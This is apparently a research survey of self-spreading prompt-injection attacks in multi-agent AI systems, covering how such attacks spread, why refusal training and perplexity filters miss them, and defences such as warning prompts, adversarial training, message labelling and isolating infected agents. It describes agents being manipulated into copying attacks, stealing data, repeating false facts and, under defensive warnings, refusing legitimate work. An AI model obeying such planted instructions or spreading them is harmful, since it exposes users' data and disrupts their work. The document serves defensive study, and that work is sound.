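Lee and Tiwari tested their attack in a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents running GPT-4o. In each turn, the agents talked in random pairs. One agent started out infected. The agents had separate memories, so the attack could spread only through conversation.

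The number of infected agents followed an S-shaped curve. At first it grew almost exponentially, because nearly every partner of an infected agent was clean. When 90% of the town was infected, only about one partner in ten was clean, so growth slowed even though the attack was as infectious as before.

| Agents in the town | Turns until all were infected | Fewest turns possible if the number infected can at most double |
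| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 40 | 9.7 | 6 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 6 |

The measured times to full infection are not far above the minimum. Even a perfect attack would usually take longer than the minimum, because infected agents sometimes meet each other, so most conversations between an infected agent and a clean one must have spread the infection. Larger towns took fewer turns relative to their size, with five times as many agents taking only about 2.3 times as long. Exponential growth produces this pattern without any change in efficiency, though Lee and Tiwari describe the spread in larger towns as more efficient.

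These results depended on how the agents remembered conversations. The software scored each memory by its importance, how recently the agent had used it and its relevance to the current conversation, then gave the agent the three with the highest scores. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. The attack text included an instruction to give the text the top rating, which raised GPT-4o's average rating from 1.94 to 10.

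Without this instruction, an otherwise identical attack died out after three turns because other memories scored higher and the agents stopped retrieving it. An attack that infects almost every agent it reaches can therefore still die out if those agents soon stop retrieving it.

Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, and many memory systems don't ask a model to rate importance, so the result is better evidence of how much D matters than of how fast an attack would spread today.

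### Measured spread through shared files

The larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* come closer to measuring R directly. Each had 30 assistants and began with three infected files. The researchers traced each infection to its likely source, then counted how many other assistants each infected one had infected.

| Model | R for assistants infected in steps 0–15 | R for assistants infected in steps 16–30 |
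| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 |

R fell below one as the attack ran out of clean assistants. Assistants infected later also had less time left to infect others.

The early R values are based on only 19 to 30 infected assistants per model. With Kimi-K2.6, a single assistant infected 19 others, and without that assistant the early R would have been about 1.4. The researchers also designed these simulations so that the attack would not die out too easily. Most assistants were within three hops of a starting point, and at least two separate files could reach each one. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether R would exceed one in a real office.

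In these simulations, reading an infected file usually infected an assistant, but such contacts were too few for rapid growth. In the smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected file took up the attacker's goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. In the large simulations, infections grew at a roughly steady rate of one new assistant every two or three time steps, without the early exponential growth seen in the town.

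Assistants also varied widely around this average. Of those infected, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading. It makes outbreaks harder to predict because most introductions die out and a few spread widely.

A file can also keep infecting assistants after its author has turned to other work. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. In another run, the first assistant to read an infected file never adopted the attack, but three others that read it later did. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of that run's 28 infections. For this kind of attack, D has to cover the file's lifetime as well as the agent's.

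There are fewer measurements of how false content spreads. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports an R of 1.13 and an average cascade size of 4.8 in a fully connected group under attack. With the paper's defence, R fell to 0.81 and the average cascade size to 2.5. As in Ju and colleagues' group chat, every agent could receive messages directly from the source, so this is weak evidence of second-hand spread.

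### Does the network's shape decide the outcome?

CORBA blocked more agents, and blocked them faster, in a star network than in a chain. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference for misinformation. They made one of six agents the attacker, had the group discuss questions over ten turns, and measured how often the other five answered correctly. They concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, and that networks are safer when agents are further from the attacker on average.

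The conference version, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives these results for agents running GPT-4o-mini.

| Network shape | Factual statements, first turn | Factual statements, last turn | Maths problems, first turn | Maths problems, last turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| Cycle | 93.9% | 78.2% | 87.1% | 83.9% |
| Tree | 93.9% | 75.0% | 87.6% | 83.0% |
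| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% | 86.7% | 84.8% |
| Everyone connected | 94.1% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 85.8% |

On factual statements, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points in the star and by 9 in the chain. Connectivity alone can't explain the difference, because the fully connected group has the most connections and the shortest distances, yet it lost only 14 points. Its agents heard from the attacker every turn, but also from four honest agents. On maths problems, the network's shape made little difference, and the star did slightly better than the chain. Agents can check a calculation themselves, so they may depend less on their neighbours.

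An attacker's position in a network can matter more than the network's shape. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested groups of six agents across six model families. The attack succeeded 65% of the time from the centre of a star network, 24% from an outer agent of the star and 33% in a fully connected group. An attacker at a random position in the star would succeed about 31% of the time, almost the same as in the fully connected group.

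This also helps explain why CORBA did so well in a star network from a random starting point. An agent needs to read a copied instruction only once to obey it, and if the central agent obeys, it passes the instruction to everyone. An agent weighing a claim can compare it with what its other neighbours say, so a central agent surrounded by honest ones is harder to mislead. A misled outer agent can influence the others only through the central one.

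Other experiments rank the shapes differently. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often agents completed harmful tasks. On the computer-use tasks in OS-Harm, the rate was 15.9% in a chain, 13.6% when all agents were connected to each other, 9.1% in a star and 4.5% for a single agent. On the web-browsing tasks in BrowserART, fully connected agents completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent. The chain was the safest shape for factual statements in *NetSafe* but the worst on OS-Harm, perhaps because agents in a chain see only part of the task. The OS-Harm and BrowserART tests involved harmful requests rather than contagion, so they are only indirect evidence about spread.

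*Share-Borne AI Virus* found almost no correlation between network structure and the share of assistants infected. The correlations for nine measures, including group size and the number of sharing partners, were between −0.05 and +0.07. Among assistants with similar amounts of work in the large simulations, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others were eventually infected. Being well connected mattered more for passing the attack on. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose files were read by the most others.

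The tested networks had no extreme hubs, so attacks could spread differently in a real company with one document that everyone opens. Knowing which agents read untrusted text and how many others read their output is more useful to a designer than choosing a chain over a star, which can't make a group safe by itself.

### What the attack does to its host

A disease that kills its host quickly may have little time to spread. Attacks on agents face a similar trade-off, but its effect depends on what the agent must do to pass the attack on.

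A blocking prompt avoids part of the trade-off between damage and spread. In Zhou and colleagues' CORBA attack, the agent's useless output also infects its neighbours, so damaging the host makes it spread the attack more reliably. The damage still shortens the infectious period, because someone who gets no answer is likely to stop the run. A blocked agent also doesn't write the emails or reports that could carry the attack to another group.

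An attack can steal data only if the agents it infects still function well. Lee and Tiwari describe infected agents as abandoning their separate roles and all running the same attack instructions, but an attack that left the database agent or the coding agent confused would spread without stealing anything.

The shared-file attack depends even more on infected assistants continuing to work, because they spread it by completing ordinary writing tasks. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent at least one file to the attacker's service. In the large simulations, the service received an average of 29 files per run with GPT-5.6 Luna and 73 with GPT-OSS-120B. Each file gave the attacker a chance to copy private information and to infect another reader.

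Ordinary work can help or hinder spreading. In the paired meetings, it distracted agents from raising the attack with their partners, but the shared-file attack reached new readers through it. More work did not always lead to more infections, though. The two more resistant models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, had their lowest infection rates in the busiest of the smaller simulations, where infected files made up a smaller share of what clean assistants read.

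A false belief does the least damage to its host. An assistant with the wrong bank account for one supplier can answer every other question correctly, so other agents have no reason to distrust it. The belief therefore has a long infectious period, but few opportunities to spread, because the assistant repeats it only when the supplier comes up. It may also weaken with each retelling, as the influence of social-media comments did in Hsu and colleagues' chains.

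How harmful the payload looks also affects how far an attack spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept the spreading instructions the same but replaced the mostly harmless goals with ones that would weaken security, leak data or falsify records.

| Model | Runs reaching a fourth hop, mostly harmless goals | Runs reaching a fourth hop, security-related goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% | 8% |
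| Kimi-K2.6 | 44% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 39% |

The security-related goals had one run per simulation instead of two, but the drop is large for every model. Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast in *NetSafe*, where misinformation spread from one agent to the rest while groups largely resisted biased and harmful content. A false fact that looks harmless may therefore spread more easily than an openly destructive instruction.

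### Comparing the kinds

Blocking prompts probably spread fastest within a group, but they are unlikely to get far beyond it. The evidence for lasting over many hops is strongest for actions copied word for word into instruction files, as in the 20-hop runs of paired meetings. False facts may last longest, but the evidence that they keep spreading without their source is weak. Data theft along a pipeline has the most steps that can fail, although it may need to reach only three agents.

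The experiments behind this ranking used different models and different definitions of infection, so the percentages below are not directly comparable.

| Kind of attack | What agents copy | Chance per contact | Need for coordination | Persistence | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking prompt | The prompt or an equivalent text | Not measured; studies report the share of a group blocked | None | Until the conversation ends, unless something restarts it | High, because useful answers stop |
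| False fact | A claim, often reworded | Not measured between honest agents without access to the source | None | Acceptance unchanged five rounds after the source fell silent | Low; a memory classifier flagged one of five beliefs stored without instructions |
| Theft through saved email | The exact text, with a new list of private details | About 20% per email in the main test | Low, since one assistant copies the text and collects the data | As long as the email stays in the store; infectious period not measured | High for anyone who reads the draft |
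| Theft along a pipeline | The exact text, with a data field that changes | Not measured for each hop | High, with at least three agents acting in order | Not measured after the task ends | Attack text appears in messages between agents; how often users notice not measured |
| Action stored in an instruction file | Mostly the exact text | About 50% per meeting | None | Survived five restarts in all 90 trials of a similar attack | Text is readable in the file; how often owners notice not measured |
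| Goal spread through shared files | The goal and a short instruction, with an outside service restoring the rest | 69–100% per infected file read | Low, but the attacker's service must stay online | Almost no loss from memory over 15 time steps | Text is readable in files; a memory classifier flagged all 104 infected memories |

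## Why do defences built on refusal miss these attacks?

Safety training mainly teaches a model to recognise harmful content, but most steps in self-spreading attacks look like office work. The results for security-related goals in *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggest that this training still slows some of these attacks.

### What refusal training and filters judge

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests, such as "How do I build a weapon?", and rewarding it for declining. The model learns to judge whether a request, or the answer to it, is harmful in itself. Many developers also use content filters, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs.

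Such filters often judge a request by its subject. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the ones on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. An older Claude model answers instead. Judging by subject can cause odd mistakes. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" once set off the filters on the earlier Fable 5.

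Anthropic has since made its filters more selective, and Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. This change doesn't help the firm with the three agents, because an email about a supplier's invoice has nothing to do with biology or hacking. The filters guard against users who want something dangerous from the model, but the user is usually the victim in a self-spreading attack.

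### Ordinary acts with a harmful result

An agent may have good reason to repeat a message, for example when another agent missed it, and one repetition uses only a few tokens. CORBA is harmful because every infected agent repeats the message at every turn. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect this, because each copy looks no worse than the first.

Some blocking attacks work by causing a refusal. The security company Forcepoint found a web page with a false notice saying that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page's content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* classes this as denial of service. A model trained to respect copyright might obey the notice and refuse a legitimate question, so stricter refusal training could make this attack more effective.

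A model has even less reason to refuse a false fact. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and a message with a fraudster's account number can be identical to a genuine one except for the digits. A model might refuse to repeat an insult, but it has no reason to refuse an account number unless it knows the number is wrong.

In a data theft, each agent does its normal job, and the harm lies mostly in where the data goes. Sending the same file to the firm's accountant could be harmless. Dividing the work also hides the purpose of each step, which may partly explain why, in Chang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o helped steal login keys far more often in a group than alone.

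### Three safety checks against CORBA

Zhou and colleagues tested whether common defences against jailbreaks would detect CORBA, their blocking prompt. They first had GPT-4o rate the prompt's danger from 0 to 1. This caught CORBA some of the time, but much less often than the older attack, which openly tells agents to ignore their earlier instructions and repeat an action. When they then used GPT-4o to monitor the agents' messages during a run, it intercepted CORBA less than 25% of the time.

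The third check measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perfectly predictable text scores 1, and gibberish scores very high. This makes perplexity useful against jailbreaks that contain computed strings of nonsense.

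| Model used to measure perplexity | Normal messages | CORBA | Older attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.934 | 1.952 | 2.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.740 | 1.743 | 3.923 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.705 | 1.707 | 1.783 |

CORBA's perplexity was within 1% of normal for all three models. Ordinary messages almost certainly vary by more than that, so a perplexity filter could not tell CORBA's messages from ordinary ones. The older attack stood out clearly only with Gemma.

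These results are good evidence that safety checks miss CORBA, but not that CORBA is hard to detect. The instructions for GPT-4o mentioned violence, pornography and unspecified "safety hazards", but not repetition or lack of progress. A monitor that looked for agents sending one another the same useless message would detect CORBA much more easily. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often the two GPT-4o checks flagged harmless conversations.

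### Ignoring a planted instruction is a different skill

A model refuses a harmful request by judging what it is being asked to do, but to resist prompt injection it has to work out who is asking. It may need to ignore an instruction that would be fine coming from its user. OpenAI treats this as a separate training aim, called Instruction Hierarchy, in which models learn to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

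The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues mostly measured this second skill. They chose target actions that fitted the agent's existing task. One example was marking an email as read while sorting an inbox, which no developer would train a model to refuse.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Agents obeyed more often than that, because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the reply also hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the more resistant models did so in 1–3%. Participants eventually succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

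A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability, although within the Claude family the more capable models resisted better.

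They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A self-spreading attack may reach a different model at each hop, and a text developed against the most resistant model in a network would have a good chance against the rest.

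The competition's rates apply to models without outside protection, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters. The rates also depend on the attackers. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. A determined attacker with such a tool might succeed much more often than the competition's participants did.

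Newer models vary just as widely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on a benchmark of planted instructions: 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, so the ranking depends on which attacks are used.

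Those OpenAI tests also show that a model that resists one kind of attack won't necessarily resist another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect ones, which arrive in emails, web pages or files. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports a similar gap in an earlier competition, where 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect ones succeeded. The direct and indirect attacks used different texts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

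Claude Opus 5 is some evidence that a model can get better at resisting planted instructions without getting much better at handling harmful requests. Anthropic found that it behaved about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in long conversations involving harmful requests. But The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate on the benchmark of planted instructions fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

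An agent could also reject anything suspicious, but this can help an attacker who wants to stop it from working, for example to keep a firm from answering its email. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Under one attack, the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time.

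### When visible harm does slow the spread

The strongest evidence for refusal as a defence comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that harmful ideologies and secret-leaking text spread less well than benign ideologies. They argue that a harmful text has to jailbreak each agent it reaches, so developers' work against jailbreaks also protects groups of agents.

Refusal can stop an epidemic even if it doesn't work every time. In the paired meetings, if each infected agent had three meetings, halving the infection rate would cut the reproduction number from about 1.5 to 0.75, and the outbreak would die out.

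However, a model's judgement of harm depends on how the text describes the action. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the openly harmful ideologies but still spread the attack that deleted a user's files. The attack's text described the deletion as tidying up a shared computer after its previous user. In a conversation about the cryptocurrency advertisement, one agent warned that it would not do anything deceptive or manipulative towards outsiders. Its infected partner replied that the protocol only involved creating a file and editing the agent's instructions, and the agent then adopted the protocol.

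The mystical style of many attack texts may also make their harm harder to recognise. When the researchers removed this style, the harmful texts became less effective on average. They suggest the style may disguise a harmful ideology and so act as a "soft" jailbreak.

Two models gave the spreading itself as a reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the attack on git as a self-propagating worm that was harmful whatever its stated purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to pass on the install script and added that a self-replicating mechanism would be unsafe even with a benign payload. The researchers could not develop even a benign action text that Sonnet would spread. Gemini resisted somewhat less when its SOUL.md was empty.

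Capability doesn't explain this difference. The researchers developed the texts on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than GPT-5.4, yet GPT-5.4 resisted the action attacks no better. Its resistance to the AI supremacy ideology didn't protect it from a harmful instruction presented as routine. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the models, but these experiments can't show which part of the training caused it.

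### Could a model refuse to pass instructions on?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that a model can refuse to spread a text whatever its payload. Developers could train models directly to do this or add a warning to the system prompt. The difficulty is deciding which instructions an agent should refuse to pass on.

A rule against passing on any instruction from an outsider would stop the firm's agents from doing their jobs. When a customer writes "please send me my last invoice", for example, the email assistant is supposed to pass that instruction to the database agent.

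A narrower rule would cover only text that contains a request to copy it. It would apply to Morris II and Prompt Infection, but also to many legitimate documents. The MIT licence, which covers much open-source software, requires anyone who copies the software to include the licence notice. A coding agent that removed the notice would put its owner in breach. Similarly, manufacturers ask dealers to pass on safety recalls, and security teams ask staff to forward warnings.

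Even instructions written for AI agents can be harmless. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found web pages with instructions for agents to adopt a playful tone or remind users to check facts themselves. An agent doesn't have to follow these instructions, but treating every such page as an attack would cause many false alarms.

The most practical rule may be for an agent to refuse any message that tells it to add text to its own standing instructions and get other agents to do the same, unless its owner has asked for this. Few ordinary messages make both requests. A company might want to distribute a new policy to its agents this way, but it could update their instruction files directly.

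Such a rule would leave large gaps. A false bank account number comes with no instruction that an agent could refuse. The rule also wouldn't stop a retrieval store or an outside service from making the copies. Data theft may not need self-copying when agents share their full message histories.

Even where the rule applies, it depends on the agent knowing who gave an instruction. Forwarding an email is ordinary work if the user asked for it but may spread an attack if the instruction came from the email itself, and the forwarded text can be identical in both cases. An agent is better placed than a filter to tell the difference because it can see the user's request, but Ye and colleagues found that models often mistake text from a tool for the user's words.

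## Which defences have been shown to stop the spread?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses to pass on self-copying texts even without special instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues got similar behaviour from more susceptible models by adding one paragraph to the models' instructions. This paragraph protects the agent that receives an attack. Other defences change the messages between agents, cut off infected agents or limit what an agent may do.

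### A one-paragraph warning

The paragraph is about 70 words long. It tells the agent that some other agents carry self-spreading patterns of thought or goals, and asks it to recognise these, not adopt them and help stop them. It also tells the agent to refuse any request to do something and get the next agent to do it too. The researchers used the first version they generated, without trying to improve it.

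Adding the warning to the clean agents' default SOUL.md almost completely stopped the four action attacks from spreading in paired meetings. Without it, these attacks infected about half the agents they reached.

An attacker who knows about a defence can try to get around it, so the researchers ran their automated selection against agents that had the warning. The model that rewrote the attack texts could read the full conversations, including the refusals. After 15 rounds, none of the more than 150 texts had spread beyond one hop. Most failed to convince even the first agent. A few agents carried out the action but refused to pass the text on.

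The most successful attempt was a new version of the cryptocurrency advertisement that presented the copying as a practical tip for other agents. It infected about 5% of the agents exposed to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off, because an explicit instruction to spread the text matches what the warning describes, but agents soon stop passing on a text that mentions spreading only vaguely.

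The search covered only action attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the selection method normally gave each text just three meetings per hop. A text that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three meetings, so the search could have discarded some weak but workable attacks. The researchers say that a jailbreak might make an agent ignore the warning. The shared-file attack might get past the warning too, because an outside service does the copying.

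### When the warned agent cures the infected one

In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to remove the attack from SOUL.md. One cured agent replaced the attack with a recovery note, in which it listed the persuasive techniques that had worked on it and credited its partner with catching them. It also told its future sessions to assume that their files could be compromised and to put scepticism before efficiency.

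A cure shortens the time an agent stays infectious and may protect it from reinfection. But it works by getting the agent to rewrite its instruction file on an unfamiliar agent's advice. The attack spread the same way, so an attacker could pose as an agent offering a cure.

Not every agent needs the warning to prevent an epidemic. If a share v of agents is immune and agents meet at random, the reproduction number falls from R to R × (1 − v). It drops below one when

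v > 1 − 1/R.

For the action attacks with three meetings per infected agent, R was about 1.5, so protecting a little over a third of the agents would be enough to stop the spread. An R of 3 would require protecting two-thirds. If too few agents are protected, infected agents can reinfect cleaned ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once an attack is widespread, removing it may require resetting most infected agents at once.

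The experiment did not measure how often the warning makes agents reject legitimate requests. One warned agent apologised in case the suspicious message had been a genuine system test. If a company asked its agents to pass on a new procedure, many could refuse.

### Warnings against other kinds of attack

Other researchers have tested warnings as a defence against blocking attacks and false knowledge, with less consistent results. The studies used different models and definitions of success, so the table is mainly useful for seeing the change within each row.

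| Attack | Models | Success without a warning | Success with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four action attacks in paired meetings | Mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | About 50% | Almost zero |
| AgentWorm's attack on AGENTS.md | Average of four models | 65% | 37% with the most effective wording |
| Circular delegation that crashes a run | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% |
| Circular delegation that crashes a run | GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% |
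| False claims on a simulated web | Small models | 84.4% | 79.7% |

AgentWorm's attack had the same basic structure as the action attacks, but warnings were much less effective against it, perhaps because the attacker could try several times and the models were different. The near-total protection in the paired meetings may therefore not carry over to another model or product.

Reminding agents to be sceptical had little effect on false claims because the reminder doesn't tell them which claims are false. Fact-checking agents can help with that, but only when they have better evidence than the agents they check.

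### Training against an attacker that adapts

Developers can also build resistance into the model itself. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trains alongside the models it wants to protect. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training as a repeated game:

1. The software chooses a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending an access key to an outside address. It also chooses where the attack may go, for example in one search result.
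2. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defender. It can usually see what the defender did, then revise the text and try again, up to a limit.
3. The software puts the final version into the defender's task and lets the defender continue.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
5. Both models learn from the result, and the next game begins.

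The defender can't do well by refusing everything, because it must also finish its work. GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as the defenders improve, and it plays against many different defenders so that it doesn't learn the weaknesses of only one. A fixed set of attacks would be less useful, since a model can learn to recognise those examples and still be vulnerable to new ones.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that forged reasoning, the kind of attack that Ye and colleagues used, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, so the improvement did not come from the model simply doing less.

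The training has been tested most directly on data theft, unauthorised code and destructive actions, which Wallace and colleagues give as examples of GPT-Red's goals. Their examples do not include stopping a group of agents from working or getting agents to repeat a false belief to one another. They also concern a single agent, so success in this game is evidence that attacks will succeed on fewer agents, but it does not measure how attacks spread between them.

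After GPT-Red found injections that copy themselves, OpenAI added self-copying to GPT-Red's goals. An attack now has to make the target model carry out a task and repeat the injected text somewhere others can read it, such as an outgoing email. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade news report, the training tasks feature email and calendar connections in particular. OpenAI expects training on these attacks to make future models better at resisting them.

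That is a reasonable expectation, but OpenAI's announcement gave no before-and-after results for self-copying. In Xiao's tests, some attacks spread with GPT-6 Luna and none with GPT-6.1 Sol, but the comparison can't show how much training against copying contributed to either result.

The game also leaves out an important stage of persistent attacks, because Wallace and colleagues don't allow GPT-Red to change privileged files such as AGENTS.md. That restriction is realistic for an outsider's first message, but AgentWorm's attack gets the agent itself to edit the file. A model trained in this game therefore practises resisting the first message, but gets little practice at distrusting an instruction file that already contains the attack.

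### Labelling messages between agents

A message from one agent can look to the next like a request from the user. To prevent this, Lee and Tiwari add the sending agent's name to the start of every message, a defence they call LLM Tagging. They tested it against their copying attack, both on its own and combined with older defences against prompt injection.

The older defences included marking, which adds a special symbol to distinguish an agent's text from the user's. Another was a rule that agents must never change the user's instructions. A third, the sandwich defence, repeats the user's request before and after the previous agent's message.

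| Defence | Attacks that succeeded without labels | Attacks that succeeded with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking | 76% | 0% |
| Instruction never to change the user's request | At least 76% | 3% |
| Sandwich defence | Nearly all | 16% |

Labels alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. A label shows the agent where a message came from, but not how to handle any instructions in it. Agents often have good reason to follow a colleague's instructions, so the label alone gives them no reason to refuse. Combining labels with other defences probably works because the label shows the agent which text the other defence applies to.

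The result for marking shows why defences need testing against an attacker who adapts. Marking stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari changed the attack text by hand so that the marking symbol no longer stood out. After that, 76% of attacks succeeded. They do not describe a similar attempt to defeat marking and labels together, so the zero in the table shows only that the combination stopped the handcrafted attacks they tried. They note that automatically generated attacks might do better.

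It is unclear which payloads the defence experiment included, so its results can't show whether the combinations work equally well against theft, scams and other aims. The experiment also used models that OpenAI has since replaced, but the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured suggests that newer models may not respond to labels reliably either.

Labels add only a few tokens to each message, but Lee and Tiwari don't measure how the combinations affect ordinary work. A strict rule against letting another agent's message change the task could disrupt the database agent, which depends on the email assistant to tell it what to look up.

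This kind of label also shows only the latest sender, so agents don't get a record of a claim's original source, which would help against false knowledge.

### Cutting off infected agents

A detector that reads one message at a time, such as the Virtual Donkey, can miss a pattern that becomes clear across a group of agents. *G-Safeguard* (2025) treats the group as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. A graph neural network, a model that learns from points and their connections, uses what each agent and its neighbours wrote to estimate which agents are under attack. The software then cuts the links those agents use to send messages.

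The tests of *G-Safeguard* covered prompt injection, hostile tool results and poisoned memories. Poisoned memories include false knowledge, so the method doesn't depend on finding an explicit command. However, the detector learns from labelled examples of attacks, and an attacker who knows this could try to make an infected agent's messages resemble those of its neighbours.

Later work focuses more on honest agents that become infected. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes them from the original attacker. It replaces the attacker but tries to restore the infected agents, which keeps more of the group working than cutting off every agent that repeats the attack.

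Isolation has to happen quickly to prevent an outbreak. In the paired meetings, isolating each infected agent after it had met one clean agent would have kept R at about 0.5. Waiting until it had met three would have let the outbreak grow, even if the software eventually caught every infected agent.

False claims are harder to remove this way because they can remain after their source has gone, as happened when Yu and colleagues silenced an agent promoting one. Cutting off the source protects agents that have not heard from it, but the others still need a correction, and the software must remove the claim from shared storage.

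A detector can also isolate the wrong agent. In Yan and colleagues' object-tracking stories, most of the group often accepted the lie, so software that treats disagreement as a sign of infection might have silenced the honest witness. To avoid this, the software would need evidence about the claim as well as the pattern of messages.

How much isolating an agent disrupts work depends on that agent's job. If an outer agent in a star network is cut off, the other five can still work through the centre, but cutting off the central agent stops the group's work along with the attack. The firm's email assistant is similarly hard to replace because it is the only agent that reads customer mail.

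### Limiting what an agent may do

Training and detectors sometimes miss an attack, so the remaining defence is to limit the damage an infected agent can do. OpenAI compares this to how companies protect customer service staff from fraud. An employee may believe a dishonest customer, but the payment system can still cap the refund. Similarly, turn limits and token budgets cap the turns and tokens a blocking attack can use, even when every agent obeys the malicious prompt.

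**Writing to instruction files.** In the paired meetings, infected agents that kept the attack outside SOUL.md passed it on only 17% of the time. If a limit on writing to SOUL.md had reduced every infected agent to that rate, R would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.5 at three meetings each. An infected agent would then have needed about six meetings to keep the attack going.

That calculation probably overstates the benefit, because the agents that chose other files may already have been less convinced. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test a write limit, but they conclude that an editable file in the system prompt makes agents much more susceptible.

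Direct tests show that limiting what agents write can work but often blocks useful changes too. AgentWorm's sandbox and the owner approval required by Wang and colleagues both had this problem, while Ma and colleagues' separate memory for outside claims was more selective. These tests covered saved instructions and false information, but none used an automated attacker that kept adapting to the defence.

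A company can choose a stricter limit for agents that rarely need to learn. For example, it could let its email assistant save customers' preferences in ordinary memory but allow only an administrator to change the assistant's instruction file. This would make the email assistant only slightly less useful, but it would limit a personal assistant that is supposed to adapt to its owner much more.

**Sending data out.** OpenAI describes data theft as a path from a source, where an attacker can influence the agent, to a sink, an action that can do harm. A check at the sink doesn't have to recognise the attack. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether an assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the assistant to find another way to do the task.

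OpenAI's Safe Url has an advantage over a filter on incoming text, because a well-written injection can be as hard to recognise as a lie. It protects only against data theft, not against false information or blocking attacks. Even when it stops a theft, the malicious text can keep spreading among the agents. OpenAI doesn't report how many thefts Safe Url prevents or how often it interrupts legitimate work, and reports no test against attackers trying to bypass it.

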